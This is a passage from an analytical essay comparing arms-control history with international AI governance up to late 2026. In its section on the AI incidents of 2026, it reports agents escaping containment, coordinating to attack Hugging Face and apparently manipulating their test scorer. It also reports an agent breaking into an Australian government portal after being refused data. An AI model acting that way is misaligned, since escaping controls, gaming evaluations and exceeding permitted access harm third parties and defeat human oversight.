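The Soviet Union signed the convention and then expanded its programme. In the early 1970s it created Biopreparat, an organisation that officially made medicines. The programme as a whole employed tens of thousands of people and worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States accused the Soviet Union of breaking the convention, but some eminent American scientists found the meat story plausible.

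Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak. In 1994 the biologist Matthew Meselson and his colleagues published a map showing that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory. Foreign inspectors visited some of Biopreparat's sites in the early 1990s, but Russia never opened its military laboratories to them.

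Governments began to negotiate a verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention in 1995. The 2001 draft would have required countries to declare their most relevant laboratories and factories, accept random visits to them and allow investigations of suspicious ones. In July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected it. He said it would not increase confidence that countries were complying, and would put secret defence work and confidential business information at risk. The American drug industry's trade association had opposed routine visits, fearing that inspectors would learn trade secrets and that a mistaken suspicion could ruin a company's reputation.

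Many European governments thought imperfect checks were better than none. But the objection about defence secrets had some basis. That September, The New York Times revealed that American agencies had been secretly studying germ weapons for defensive purposes, and had built a copy of a Soviet germ bomb. Inspectors might have exposed such work, or mistaken it for a weapons programme, so the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe applied to the United States as well as to Iraq. In December the American delegation proposed ending the negotiations, and a review conference broke up without agreement.

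The members of the Biological Weapons Convention set up a working group in 2022 to discuss verification, among other subjects. Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2025 that his government would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system. *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban* (Prior, 2026) reported in November 2026 that the convention still had no independent inspection body.

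### How well rivalry explains the record

The Krasnoyarsk radar and the Biopreparat laboratories make an unusually good comparison because the same government was using them to break two treaties at the same time. Mikhail Gorbachev's government gave up the radar, which the Americans had photographed, but kept hiding the laboratories, which they hadn't been able to see into. A change of leader or warmer relations can't explain the difference. The radar was also less valuable, which may have made it easier to give up.

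The earlier model of cheating predicts that a ban like the biological one will fail. With yearly periods and a discount factor of 0.9, cooperation survived if the response to cheating came within six years. Seventeen years passed between the convention taking effect and Yeltsin's admission. The Americans had strong suspicions after five years, but they couldn't credibly threaten to rebuild weapons they had given up because they didn't want them. For the same reason, they complied without any threat. In the terms of Downs and colleagues, the convention was shallow for the United States but deep for the Soviet Union.

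Relative gains help explain when the superpowers limited their missiles. Until the late 1960s, a freeze would have left the Soviet Union behind. By about 1970 it had caught up in land-based missiles, so a freeze gave neither side an advantage. Parity isn't necessary for every agreement. When the two countries agreed to the test ban in 1963, the United States had several times as many warheads as the Soviet Union, but the ban barely affected that balance. China's position today resembles the Soviet one before 1970. It has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia each have more than 5,000, including retired ones.

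Parity is also harder to define for three countries than for two. Suppose A, B and C each insist on having at least as many warheads as the other two combined, in case those two join forces. A needs at least B + C, and B needs at least A + C. Adding these conditions gives 0 ≥ 2C, so both can be met only if C has none. A commission appointed by the US Congress concluded in 2023 that American nuclear forces must be able to deter Russia and China at the same time. Deterrence doesn't strictly require matching their combined numbers, since a country only needs enough weapons to survive an attack that it can still retaliate. But the more a government thinks it needs to match its rivals, the fewer three-way deals it will accept.

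Fear after the Cuban missile crisis probably hastened the test ban, but it didn't solve the problem of verifying a ban on underground tests.

Rivalry is a less complete explanation for why these treaties ended. New rivals outside the treaties contributed to the end of the ABM, INF and New START agreements, and alleged cheating also contributed to the end of the INF Treaty. Domestic politics played a part throughout. Many Republicans had wanted missile defences for years before Bush withdrew from the ABM Treaty, and in 1999 the Senate had voted 51 to 48 against a ban on all nuclear tests. Joining a treaty takes a two-thirds vote in the Senate, but Bush withdrew from the ABM Treaty and Trump from the INF Treaty without any vote.

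### Where advanced AI fits

The hardware behind frontier AI is closer to missiles than to germs. Large data centres are hard to hide from satellites and use a lot of electricity, and few companies can make the most advanced chips. A trained model is more like a germ, because anyone who obtains a copy can make more, and a copy fits on equipment small enough to conceal.

A satellite picture of a data centre shows that the building exists and roughly how big it is, but not whether its chips are training a dangerous model or running a bank's software. Pictures of missiles had the same weakness, since they didn't show how many warheads each one carried. Governments could check a cap on the number of large data centres much as they checked compliance with SALT. A rule about what the chips compute would need something closer to the on-site inspections under the 1987 INF Treaty, and proposals for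 such inspections already exist.

Missiles are a poor comparison for AI because their ownership was different. Governments ordered the missiles, owned them and earned nothing from them, so the two leaders who agreed to destroy 2,700 of them hurt no customers, and no companies except some arms manufacturers. Private companies own most frontier AI and sell it to civilians. A government that limits AI therefore reduces those companies' income as well as its own military strength, and it needs access to private premises to prove that it has limited AI.

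AI companies might resist inspections as the drug industry did in 2001, but the chemical industry was more cooperative. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 lets international inspectors into private chemical plants, and the main American industry association helped work out the procedures and urged the Senate to approve the treaty. Inspectors at a chemical plant can look for large quantities of particular substances, which reveals less about a company's methods than a search for unknown microbes would. Similarly, AI companies are more likely to accept inspectors who measure how much computing takes place than inspectors who examine the models themselves.

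The Sverdlovsk leak also bears on the claim that racing to build advanced AI is a stag hunt because a country that races endangers itself. The Soviet government was making anthrax in a city of more than a million people, and the leak killed its own citizens. The government continued the programme for more than a decade afterwards. Soviet leaders may have thought the danger small compared with the advantage, or many of them may not have known the truth about the leak. A government could misjudge a secret AI project for either reason.

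## Do disasters produce agreements?

The anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk didn't persuade the Soviet government to give up germ weapons. Many people nevertheless expect a disaster to produce agreements that diplomacy hasn't. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, make a careful version of this argument for Chatham House, a British think tank. They think binding coordination on AI is nearly impossible at present because the United States doesn't want to constrain its companies, China can't accept outsiders inspecting its models, and most other countries want access to the technology more than they want rules.

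A crisis could change this for a while, because leaders have to decide quickly and opponents find it harder to block them. The chance disappears as attention moves on, so Wilkinson and colleagues advise governments to prepare draft treaties, emergency contacts and technical institutes beforehand. They think a crisis is most likely to produce lasting rules when it harms all the major powers about equally, people agree on what happened, suitable institutions already exist, and somebody has the authority to act fast.

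### Chernobyl and the banks

The reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government did not announce the accident until two days later, after a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. By 26 September, governments had adopted two conventions at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). One requires a country to warn others promptly of an accident whose radiation could harm them. The other sets out how countries request and offer help.

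Wilkinson and colleagues credit the disaster with binding conventions that the Cold War had blocked. The dates support this claim and their point about preparation, since the IAEA had published voluntary guidelines on both subjects in 1984 and 1985. But the conventions were shallow in Downs and colleagues' sense. They require a country to report an accident but not to make its reactors safer, and they let it choose whether to report an accident with a nuclear weapon.

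A convention on reactor safety followed only in 1994, and it relies on members reviewing each other's reports rather than on penalties. After the Fukushima meltdowns of 2011, Switzerland proposed an amendment that would have pushed countries to upgrade old reactors. The United States and Russia were among the opponents, and in 2015 governments settled for a nonbinding declaration. The second disaster struck the same industry, and governments had the same agency and a draft amendment to work with, but the upgrades were expensive.

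The financial crisis of 2007–08 produced stricter rules. Under the Basel III standards, which central bankers and regulators announced in 2010, a bank with $100 billion of risk-weighted assets needs about $7 billion of shareholders' money to operate without restrictions. The old minimum was $2 billion. The committee that wrote the standards had existed since 1974, which again supports the argument about institutions.

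Basel III is not a treaty, and each country has to put it into its own law. Governments had good reason to do so because safer banks protect first the country that regulates them, and much of that benefit, as with American cuts in CFCs, didn't depend on what other countries did. The common minimum also reduced the fear that banks would move to wherever the rules were weakest. Support weakened as the crisis receded. The last part of the package was agreed in 2017, but American regulators didn't propose adopting it until 2023, and a year later they offered to soften it after banks lobbied hard against it.

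### WannaCry

In May 2017 a program called WannaCry locked the files on more than 200,000 computers in a day and demanded payment to release them. The attack cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. Microsoft had issued a free fix two months earlier, but many organisations hadn't installed it. A researcher stopped the attack by registering a web address.

Wilkinson and colleagues find that Britain improved its own defences after the WannaCry attack, but that the attack produced very little international governance. They think it helped to clarify that hospitals are off limits, though this may overstate its effect. A group of experts from UN member states had already agreed in 2015 that governments shouldn't damage each other's critical infrastructure, and its successor broke up in June 2017, a month after the attack, without agreeing on a report.

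The attackers, whom the United States and Britain linked to North Korea, had used a tool stolen from the US National Security Agency. Installing the fix took very little effort, but an agreement to stop collecting such tools would have required the governments that use them to give up a valuable capability.

### The pandemic and the scramble for vaccines

COVID-19 is the strongest evidence against the idea that a big enough disaster will make governments cooperate. The official death toll is more than 7 million, and Wilkinson and colleagues cite estimates of 19 to 36 million for the full toll. The pandemic hit every major power, and the World Health Organization (WHO) already existed to coordinate a response.

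By the end of 2020, rich countries with about 16% of the world's people had reserved more than half of the vaccine doses then on order. Canada had ordered enough to vaccinate its population several times over. In January 2021 WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said that 49 richer countries had given more than 39 million doses, while one of the poorest had given only 25 doses. COVAX, the international scheme for sharing vaccines, aimed to deliver 2 billion doses that year but delivered less than half of that. Its main supplier was in India, which restricted exports when its own cases surged. By the end of 2021 about three-quarters of people in rich countries had received a dose, compared with fewer than one in ten in the poorest.

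Governments were competing for a scarce private good rather than mainly free riding, because a vaccine dose protects the person who gets it and nobody else can use it. Putnam's account of domestic politics fits better, because a minister who sent vaccines abroad while voters were dying at home would have struggled to stay in office. Rich governments could also say that their early orders had paid for production before anyone knew whether the vaccines would work.

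### A treaty that nobody can sign yet

WHO's members adopted a Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025. In committee the day before, 124 countries voted for it, none voted against it and 11 abstained. The agreement doesn't bind any country yet, although WHO calls it legally binding. Negotiators left the hardest question to an annex, and countries can't sign the agreement until they have adopted that annex.

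The annex would set the terms on which countries share dangerous pathogens and their genetic data, and what they get in return. *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal*, from Rebel News, a Canadian outlet hostile to the agreement, summarises the main promise. In a pandemic, participating manufacturers would offer WHO about 20% of the vaccines, treatments and tests they produce. They would donate at least half of that share and sell the rest at affordable prices. The annex still has to define which manufacturers are participating.

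The dispute is partly a commitment problem. A country that finds a new virus can share it within days, but the vaccines come months later, when the manufacturer's own government may want them all. Indonesia stopped sharing bird flu samples in 2007 because it doubted it would receive the resulting vaccines. Governments settled that quarrel in 2011 with an influenza-only scheme in which manufacturers sign contracts with WHO.

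Buder (2026), in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, reports that in December 2025 more than 80 states, many of them African, proposed standard contracts that would tie pathogen access to enforceable benefits from the outset. The European Union and other industrialised countries replied that full obligations at the earliest stage of research would slow science, burden small companies and encourage users to get samples elsewhere. The African countries want to keep control of samples and raw data, while the EU would connect existing laboratories and databases under common rules. Both proposals include binding contracts and a laboratory network coordinated by WHO, so the two sides disagree about the terms of a system, not about whether to have one.

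The negotiating countries missed their deadline of May 2026 and gave themselves another year. In September they were still discussing what counts as a "pathogen with pandemic potential" (Ramakrishnan 2026, in *WHO*). In November, Indonesia told the meeting on behalf of a group of mostly developing countries that they didn't want to depend on charity in the next pandemic (UA.News, *Anne-Claire Amprou considered for WHO group co-chair post*). That round ended on 13 November with "significant progress" but no final text. Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* lists three more sessions, in January, February and March, before a new deadline of May 2027. Without a final text, the agreement was still not open for signature in December 2026, seven years after the first Covid-19 cases.

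The pandemic did lead to one set of binding rules. In 2024, WHO's members amended the International Health Regulations, which govern how countries report outbreaks, and the changes took effect for most members in September 2025. The changes include a new top level of alert, which commits countries to much less than promising vaccines would.

The United States rejected those amendments and has left WHO. Trump ordered the withdrawal in January 2025, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. He accused WHO of mishandling the pandemic, giving in to political pressure from its members and charging the United States far more than China. He had also begun a withdrawal in 2020, which Biden reversed. WHO lost its largest funder. The departure also weakens any deal on vaccines, because Pfizer and Moderna are American, and a government outside the agreement would not have promised to let their doses leave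 the country.

### What separates the cases

| | Result between governments | Who was blamed | Cost of the fix | Could a rival gain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl | Two binding conventions in five months | The Soviet Union, which admitted part of the fault | Very low | Hardly |
| Financial crisis | Stricter standards for banks, adopted country by country | Banks and regulators in several countries | High for banks, but with benefits at home | Only by keeping looser rules |
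| WannaCry | Almost nothing new | North Korea, which denied it | Low for the software, high for giving up such tools | Yes, by keeping its tools |
| COVID-19 | Amended health rules and an unfinished treaty | China, which denied it | High, since doses would go abroad in an emergency | Yes, by controlling vaccines |

Equal harm explains less than Wilkinson and colleagues suggest. Chernobyl hurt the Soviet Union and its neighbours far more than the United States, yet agreement came within months, while governments are still arguing after a pandemic that hurt everyone. Blame alone doesn't prevent agreement, but the accused government's reaction matters. Soviet experts gave the IAEA a long, though incomplete, account of the Chernobyl accident in August 1986. China resisted an open-ended investigation into the origins of COVID-19, and Trump gave WHO's treatment of China as one of his reasons for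 withdrawing the United States from the organization.

The four cases best fit the explanation that governments agree faster when a fix requires less of them. They quickly agreed to warn each other and to strengthen their own banks, but have been much slower to promise to give up something they would badly want to keep in the next emergency. This pattern is plausible, but four cases are too few to establish it.

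Drawing lessons from famous crises also introduces bias. Suppose 100 disasters occur and ten lead to agreements. Someone who studies only those ten agreements will find a disaster behind each one and may conclude that disasters usually lead to agreements, even though 90 of the 100 did not. Wilkinson and colleagues avoid the worst of this bias by including COVID-19 and mentioning climate change. But they chose their cases to show different kinds of response, so we can't use them to estimate how often a crisis leads to rules.

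Governments can also reach agreements without a catastrophe. They banned nuclear weapons in orbit in 1967, before anyone had put one there, and banned biological weapons in 1972 without a germ war prompting them. The Kigali Amendment on HFCs, the Chatham House paper's own example of a draft that was ready in time, didn't follow a disaster either. The draft was available for years before enough governments wanted it.

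### The AI incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills, with some safeguards reduced, got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an independent testing organisation, estimated that about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages and that about 700 joined the attack, according to Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026). METR concluded that the agents were trying to manipulate the system that scored their test, but its investigators lacked some of the records and relied partly on other AI agents to read the rest. Thomas Wolf, a Hugging Face co-founder, said the attackers stole no critical data (ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla*).

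An earlier break-in came to light in September. In June, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines in Australia asked for data and was refused. It then got into an old government portal and copied internal files and unpublished statistics on Medicare, the public health system. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) reports that the data apparently included no personal information. OpenAI noticed on 11 August and told the government on 10 September, through a general email address for reporting security flaws.

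Neither event was a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl or COVID-19, and people disagree about how close they came to one. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI testing agency who now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, thinks the July attack followed nearly the same course as an attempted AI takeover would. The difference, in his view, is that agents attempting a takeover would see humans as obstacles and want full control. Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI close to zero. Delangue's company was the victim and Christiano is a director of the foundation that oversees the company responsible, yet even they lack the shared understanding that Wilkinson and colleagues consider essential.

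### Did governments change their minds?

Statements of alarm are easy to make, so a government accepting a burden it had previously refused would be better evidence. Australia comes closest. In December 2025 its government dropped a plan for mandatory AI safeguards in favor of relying mostly on existing law. Within a year it had accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the Medicare incident, including mandatory safety standards, compulsory reporting and a new regulator. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* adds that officials will consider a new crime of failing to prevent an AI model from causing harm. The agent had broken no existing Australian law, and the prime minister called the hack minor.

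The Medicare incident probably wasn't the only cause. Parliament set up an inquiry into AI in August, before OpenAI had told the government about the breach. That inquiry later asked for independent experts inside leading AI companies, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). Australia also has no frontier developer, so strict rules would mostly burden foreign companies. OpenAI says it would support compulsory reporting, which suggests it doesn't expect that requirement to be much of a burden.

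The evidence from larger powers is thinner. In the United States, legislators proposed a bill letting the Department of Homeland Security slow or shut down a model that had escaped control (The New York Sun's *Head of Company Hit by Rogue AI Model Backs Consequences for Attacks*), but that is evidence only of what the bill's sponsors want. The European Union already had a reporting rule. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the rule covered the Hugging Face attack but may not cover future ones. In September the United States and China agreed on an incident channel, and some companies paused part of their work. More capable models were appearing in the same months, so the timing alone can't show that the incidents led to the agreement or the pauses.

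Comparing Australia with other countries would help show how much the Medicare incident mattered. If governments that suffered no break-in tighten their rules as much as Australia does, the incident probably mattered less than a general rise in concern. Its effect will also be clearer later, because Australia still has to pass its laws and enforce them after news coverage fades.

Governments had two binding conventions five months after Chernobyl, but no similar convention on AI incidents five months after the attack on Hugging Face, though that attack also did far less damage. Countries would give up little by accepting a duty to warn others about an escaped model, so a worse incident could plausibly lead them to accept one, especially if a draft were ready. The leading countries would give up much more by accepting a limit on training. A serious incident might even make them less willing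 to accept one, because an AI that can break into a company's systems without being told to could also be used to break into a rival country's systems.

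## What AI diplomacy has produced since 2023

Governments agree more readily to warn each other than to give something up, and AI diplomacy has followed that pattern. Since 2023 it has produced declarations at four summits, a treaty on human rights, a UN panel of scientists and a plan for the United States and China to tell each other about AI accidents. None of these limits how capable an AI system may be. Most are not binding, and the few promises specific enough to break are hard for other countries to check.

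### Four summits and a treaty

Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023. They promised to study the risks of frontier AI and to keep meeting. In Seoul the following May, ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to work towards common thresholds for severe risks, but China didn't sign. Sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu AI, made a more specific promise in Seoul to publish safety limits and not to develop or release any model whose risks they couldn't keep within them. The companies choose the limits themselves, and nobody can penalise a company that ignores them.

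About 60 countries, including China and India, signed the declaration of the Paris summit in February 2025, but the United States and Britain refused. Vice President JD Vance warned in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off. The British government complained that the text was vague about global governance and contained too little about national security.

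Nearly 90 countries and international organisations endorsed the declaration of the Delhi summit in February 2026, this time including the United States, Britain and China. The declaration is voluntary and mostly about spreading the benefits of AI. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, said that same week that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI. His delegation could still endorse the declaration because it required nothing of his government. Barrett's warning about treaties applies here too, since negotiators can get almost everyone to sign if they ask for very little.

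The summits' one practical by-product was a group of government institutes that test AI models. Britain and the United States set up theirs around the time of the Bletchley meeting, and in November 2024 nine countries and the EU formed a network of such institutes. The network, which does not include China, has run joint tests.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened the first binding treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The United States, Britain and the EU signed the convention, which covers AI, human rights and democracy, but it binds only signatories that ratify it. It doesn't cover national defence, and countries may exempt activities that protect their national security. Parties report to each other on what they have done. China hasn't signed, and even if it had, the convention would do little about a race between armed rivals.

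### The United Nations

The UN took up AI well before the summits began. Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation, a charity that supports the UN, told the podcast host Mark Leon Goldberg that the UN's discussions of AI go back to 2013, when a UN human rights investigator asked whether weapons that choose their own targets would break the laws of war.

Dwan thinks governments have disagreed mainly about what makes AI dangerous. Western countries and campaign groups saw it first as a threat to human rights, while many developing countries wanted to talk about access to a technology that could help them grow. When she helped negotiate the Global Digital Compact, a set of UN principles adopted in 2024, some developing countries suspected that "safety" would become a way of keeping AI from them, as they feel the Non-Proliferation Treaty did with nuclear technology. Dwan now sees more agreement that AI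 safety needs attention. The suspicion may remain, though, and it differs from free riding because a country that fears being shut out wants better terms, which richer countries could offer.

In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with meetings planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Both deal only with civilian AI. When the Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour, and the United States and Paraguay voted against. The panel might help governments agree on how close a danger is, though it can't inspect companies or set limits. In laboratory experiments, groups cooperated much better when they knew where the threshold lay. For the panel to help in this way, the United States would have to accept its findings despite having voted against appointing its members.

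In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic briefed the UN Security Council. The Council is the only UN body that can impose obligations on every member, but the briefing imposed none, and the United States, China and Russia can each veto a resolution. According to The Brussels Times, Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments two months later, at an AI safety summit in Barbados, to set up a framework for managing AI risks by 2027, with credible independent oversight. His term ends in December 2026, so his successor will have to pursue the idea.

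### Autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for longer than any other AI danger. The talks began in 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts especially cruel weapons such as blinding lasers. In 2023 Guterres called for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026. In December 2024, 166 countries in the General Assembly voted to continue work on the subject, and only Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against. A year later the United States voted against a similar resolution. By late 2026 there was still no treaty, and Goldberg called the latest attempt to negotiate one a setback.

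The procedure is part of the problem, because the convention's members decide by consensus, so any of them can block a text. A majority could take the issue elsewhere, as other governments did when they banned landmines in 1997 without the United States, Russia or China. But the countries keenest to ban autonomous weapons mostly aren't the ones building them, so a treaty made this way might restrain very few weapons.

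Verification is even harder, because a drone that waits for a pilot's command and one that picks its own target can be the same aircraft running different software. An inspector who examined the drone would learn little about how it would behave the next day.

Softer rules haven't attracted the leading powers either. At a conference on military AI in Spain in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present signed a list of voluntary principles, but the United States and China did not.

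### Washington and Beijing

The United States and China held their first official AI talks on 14 May 2024, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. The American side raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese side complained about American restrictions on its technology. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

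The nuclear statement was worth having, but both leaders probably gave up very little by making it. Neither had shown any wish to let a machine start a nuclear war, and the United States, Britain and France had already made the same commitment in 2022. The statement didn't mention any way to check compliance, and it is hard to imagine either side accepting one, because a rival would have to examine its system for launching nuclear weapons.

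No second round of official talks followed for two years. Trump and Xi agreed to restart them in Beijing in May 2026. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, finds it remarkable that the two leading AI powers went so long without talking while the technology moved so fast. South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) reports that both governments worried about terrorists and criminal gangs misusing AI. This is an easier subject than their own rivalry, because neither side gains if a gang gets hold of a dangerous model.

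Unofficial talks had continued in the meantime. CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held* (2025) describes a meeting in Dubai in November 2025 at which more than 30 experts and former officials worked through scenarios, ranked risks and compared what each side means by "loss of control". The participants couldn't commit their governments to anything, but when official talks resumed, some people on both sides understood each other's terms.

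On 20 September 2026 the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng discussed AI during trade talks in New York, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Xi Jinping visited the White House later that week, and on 25 September the US government announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents.

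The two governments published separate but nearly identical texts, both quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The American text uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", which the White House said both sides had agreed to use, but the Chinese text uses AI. The United States promised the next exchange "by November 2026", while China promised it "in November 2026".

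The American government was careful to limit what it had agreed to. Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Rejecting global governance is consistent with making a deal with China, because in Barrett's model two countries can reach a deal without the rest if only their choices matter. But such a deal would leave everybody else without a say in a risk they share.

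### What counts as an incident?

The American announcement doesn't define "incident". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that it is unclear what the two sides would tell each other. Experts gave VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, several answers. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, expects the channel to cover AI agents that break into computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, would reserve it for serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. If Hugging Face had been a Chinese company, the break-in there might have qualified under Triolo's definition but probably not under Chan's.

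A government also can't warn another about an incident it hasn't heard about itself. Triolo points out that both countries would first need to make their big AI companies report serious incidents at home, then agree on a threshold for telling the other side, and probably assign technical staff to handle the warnings. OpenAI told Australia about the Medicare breach a month after noticing it. If an American company were as slow to tell Washington about a break-in at a Chinese bank, Beijing might find the intruder first and have to guess whether it was an attack.

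The warning also has to be believable. Suppose Beijing finds an American AI agent inside a Chinese power company and thinks there is an 80% chance that it got there by accident. A call from Washington saying so should leave that estimate at 80%, because Washington would say the same about an attack. The call helps only if it includes something an attacker would be unlikely to give away, such as instructions for shutting the agent down. But those instructions might reveal how the agent works and what else it can do. Coe and Vaynman found the same trade-off in arms inspections. Triolo thinks the channel's survival in tense periods will depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

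Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* partly blames weak bureaucracies for the failure to turn leaders' promises into cooperation. It argues that without agencies able to test models, set thresholds and follow up, an endorsement by two presidents creates "a channel rather than a process". American officials also change with each administration, so expertise may be lost. Governments can strengthen their bureaucracies without trusting each other, because each can hire engineers and write reporting rules by itself.

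Chris McGuire, a former American official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, told a panel that September's modest results may be close to the most the United States and China can achieve together. He thinks cooperation is harder because China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up.

### What happened in Shenzhen

Bessent said on 10 November that Trump's next meeting with Xi, in Shenzhen, would advance the new dialogue. He expected the two sides to compare methods of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The presidents met on 19 November and discussed AI. It is unclear whether officials also held the separate exchange promised for that month or whether the presidents' conversation replaced it.

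The day after the meeting, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). VOA reports that no written statement after the talks mentioned this agreement. According to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, Xi told Trump that the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and "ensure that AI remains under human control" (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)). The Chinese foreign ministry's account of the meeting didn't mention any limits on military systems (Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*).

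Bessent may have described a real spoken agreement that Beijing preferred not to publish, or he may have mistaken a general remark for a military promise. If China, or the United States under a future president, launches an autonomous operation in five years, it can say that it never promised not to.

Even a written version would leave a lot open. Centrum.cz asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation or a person would have to confirm every strike. An officer who has ten seconds to approve a computer's list of targets could be called "involved" despite having little time to check it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations if nobody has clearly defined which decisions people must make. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports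 that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

Trump made a broader announcement that day, telling reporters, "President Xi and I agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails." KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details of what the guardrails would be or when the two governments would negotiate them. In Shenzhen, he had warned that regulation could hold back innovation, while Xi called for human control (Benton, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Trump may have changed his mind since then, or he may have only limited guardrails in mind.

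The two governments kept competing throughout. On 16 November, three days before the presidents met, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. China did not cancel the meeting, which is mildly encouraging because it suggests the two governments can talk about accidents while competing over chips, though it also suggests that neither saw the talks as a reason to compete less.

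### A channel that China has closed before

The two countries' armed forces have a much older arrangement for avoiding accidents. Under a 1998 agreement, their officers meet to discuss dangerous encounters between ships and aircraft. According to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*, these meetings stopped in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and resumed in April 2024. The two sides have met twice a year since.

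China stopped the meetings in protest while its forces were holding large exercises around Taiwan and an accident was more likely. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China also declined the Pentagon's request for an emergency call between the two defence ministers.

This is a bad sign for the AI channel. A line that is open 90% of the time but closed during crises, when most dangerous misunderstandings happen, is much less than 90% reliable. Civilian talks are vulnerable too, since China suspended climate talks with the United States in the same week of August 2022. A government that treats dialogue as a favour will withdraw it to show displeasure, and a crisis over Taiwan could easily end the AI dialogue too.

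The record since 2024 is better. Global Times (2026), a Chinese state newspaper, reports that officers held the year's second round of maritime talks in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, during the Shenzhen summit, and that a working group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. In September the governments had promised to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The Washington meeting at least shows that officials were following up. The arrangement resumed after 20 months, probably because both sides already knew how it worked. But the improvement has come during a thaw, so we can't tell from it what would happen in the next crisis.

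### What Chinese experts want

Support for international AI governance does not necessarily mean support for slowing AI down. Chinese officials and scholars often speak more warmly of such governance than American officials do, but at a forum in Hong Kong around the start of December 2026, leading Chinese experts rejected the calls for caution from the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. Gao Wen, who runs a national laboratory and sits on a government advisory committee, said development matters above everything, according to DonanımHaber's Turkish article *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*. He would restrict only systems that could exceed their design limits or change their own goals.

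Another speaker, Gong Ke, said powerful people with interests at stake shouldn't decide the pace of progress. He compared AI to civil aviation, which has safety standards and mandatory incident reporting but still develops new aircraft. Xue Lan, a dean at Tsinghua University, agreed with the Americans that AI has begun to help improve itself, but didn't conclude that development should slow down.

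These views fit what the theory of relative gains predicts for a country that is behind. They may also be sincere judgements about the danger. Either way, they suggest that Washington could reach an agreement with Beijing on reporting much more easily than one on training.

Other Chinese scholars put more weight on the danger of the race. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University argues that the harder each country seeks security through a technological lead, the more insecure both may become, unless they accept common guardrails. This is almost exactly the security dilemma. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, she wants exchanges on incidents and testing methods to be reciprocal. The Chinese analyst Liu Chong has proposed that the two countries agree on shared terms for AI risks. Officials can't agree on when to call each other if "loss of control" means a disobedient chatbot to one side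 and an escaped system to the other.

### The Manchester Compact

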